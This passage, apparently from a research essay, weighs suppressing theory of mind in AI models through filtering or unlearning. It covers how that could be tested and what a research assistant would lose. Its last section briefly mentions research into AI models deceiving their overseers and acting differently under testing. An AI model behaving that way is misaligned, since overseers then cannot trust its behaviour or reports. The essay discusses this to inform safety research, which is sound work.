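The analogy is therefore weak, but only an experiment can show how weak. Testing filtering would be expensive. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on belief passages, and O'Brien and colleagues trained similarly sized models on 550 billion tokens. Even without a filter, a model trained on that much data might do too poorly on belief questions for anyone to detect a loss from filtering.

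Unlearning would be cheaper to test, because researchers could start from a capable open-weight model. Using the same stories for both sets, they could make questions about characters' beliefs the forget set and questions about where objects are the retain set. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), the source of the ExploreToM stories, already separates the stories that require theory of mind from those that don't. As with ablation, lower scores on one kind of story would prove little. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends also testing abilities that derive from the removed material. For theory of mind, these would include persuasion and understanding hints.

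### What a research assistant would lose

An assistant needs little theory of mind for some research, such as proving a lemma or speeding up a program, because the task itself defines success. Suppressing the ability would hurt its performance on work that depends on what somebody knows or wants.

The effects of suppressing theory of mind would probably show up first in everyday requests. A scientist who writes "rerun it without the bad batch" has a particular analysis and batch in mind. A colleague can tell which ones from what the scientist was looking at that morning. Theory of mind scores rise with scores for understanding implied meaning, though nobody has established how far one depends on the other. The assistant could ask for clarification, but it would first have to notice that the scientist had assumed it knew something it didn't. Users could write out every request in full, but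 people often don't realise which part of a request is ambiguous.

Suppressing theory of mind would do more harm to studies with human participants. In a blinded drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so whoever designs the trial has to consider what each of them could work out. A patient with a dry mouth might guess that she is on the real drug, and that belief could change how she reports her symptoms. An assistant with the ability suppressed could follow a checklist to randomise and blind, but it would struggle to foresee a misunderstanding that isn't on the list. Leslie's experiment with the swapped bags became informative only because someone suspected that three-year-olds were choosing the right bag for the wrong reason.

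Training that only changes how a model talks about minds might also have a drawback. When Kim and colleagues reversed the effect of safety training in their models, the models' answers to survey questions about values, religion and well-being moved closer to people's. They suggest that models with the usual safety training may be worse at simulating human interests, even though their theory of mind scores are no lower. An assistant used to pilot a questionnaire could therefore mislead its users even if it passed every false-belief test.

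Research on other AI systems raises the same problem. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its overseers has to ask what the model believes about the test and what it expects the overseers to notice. An assistant that couldn't reason about such beliefs would be of little help, so developers would have to leave this research to people or to a separate model under closer supervision. Some problems with AI systems can be found without theory of mind. For example, if several AI agents share a project and one is working from an old version of a file, a researcher could discover this from a log of who opened which version.
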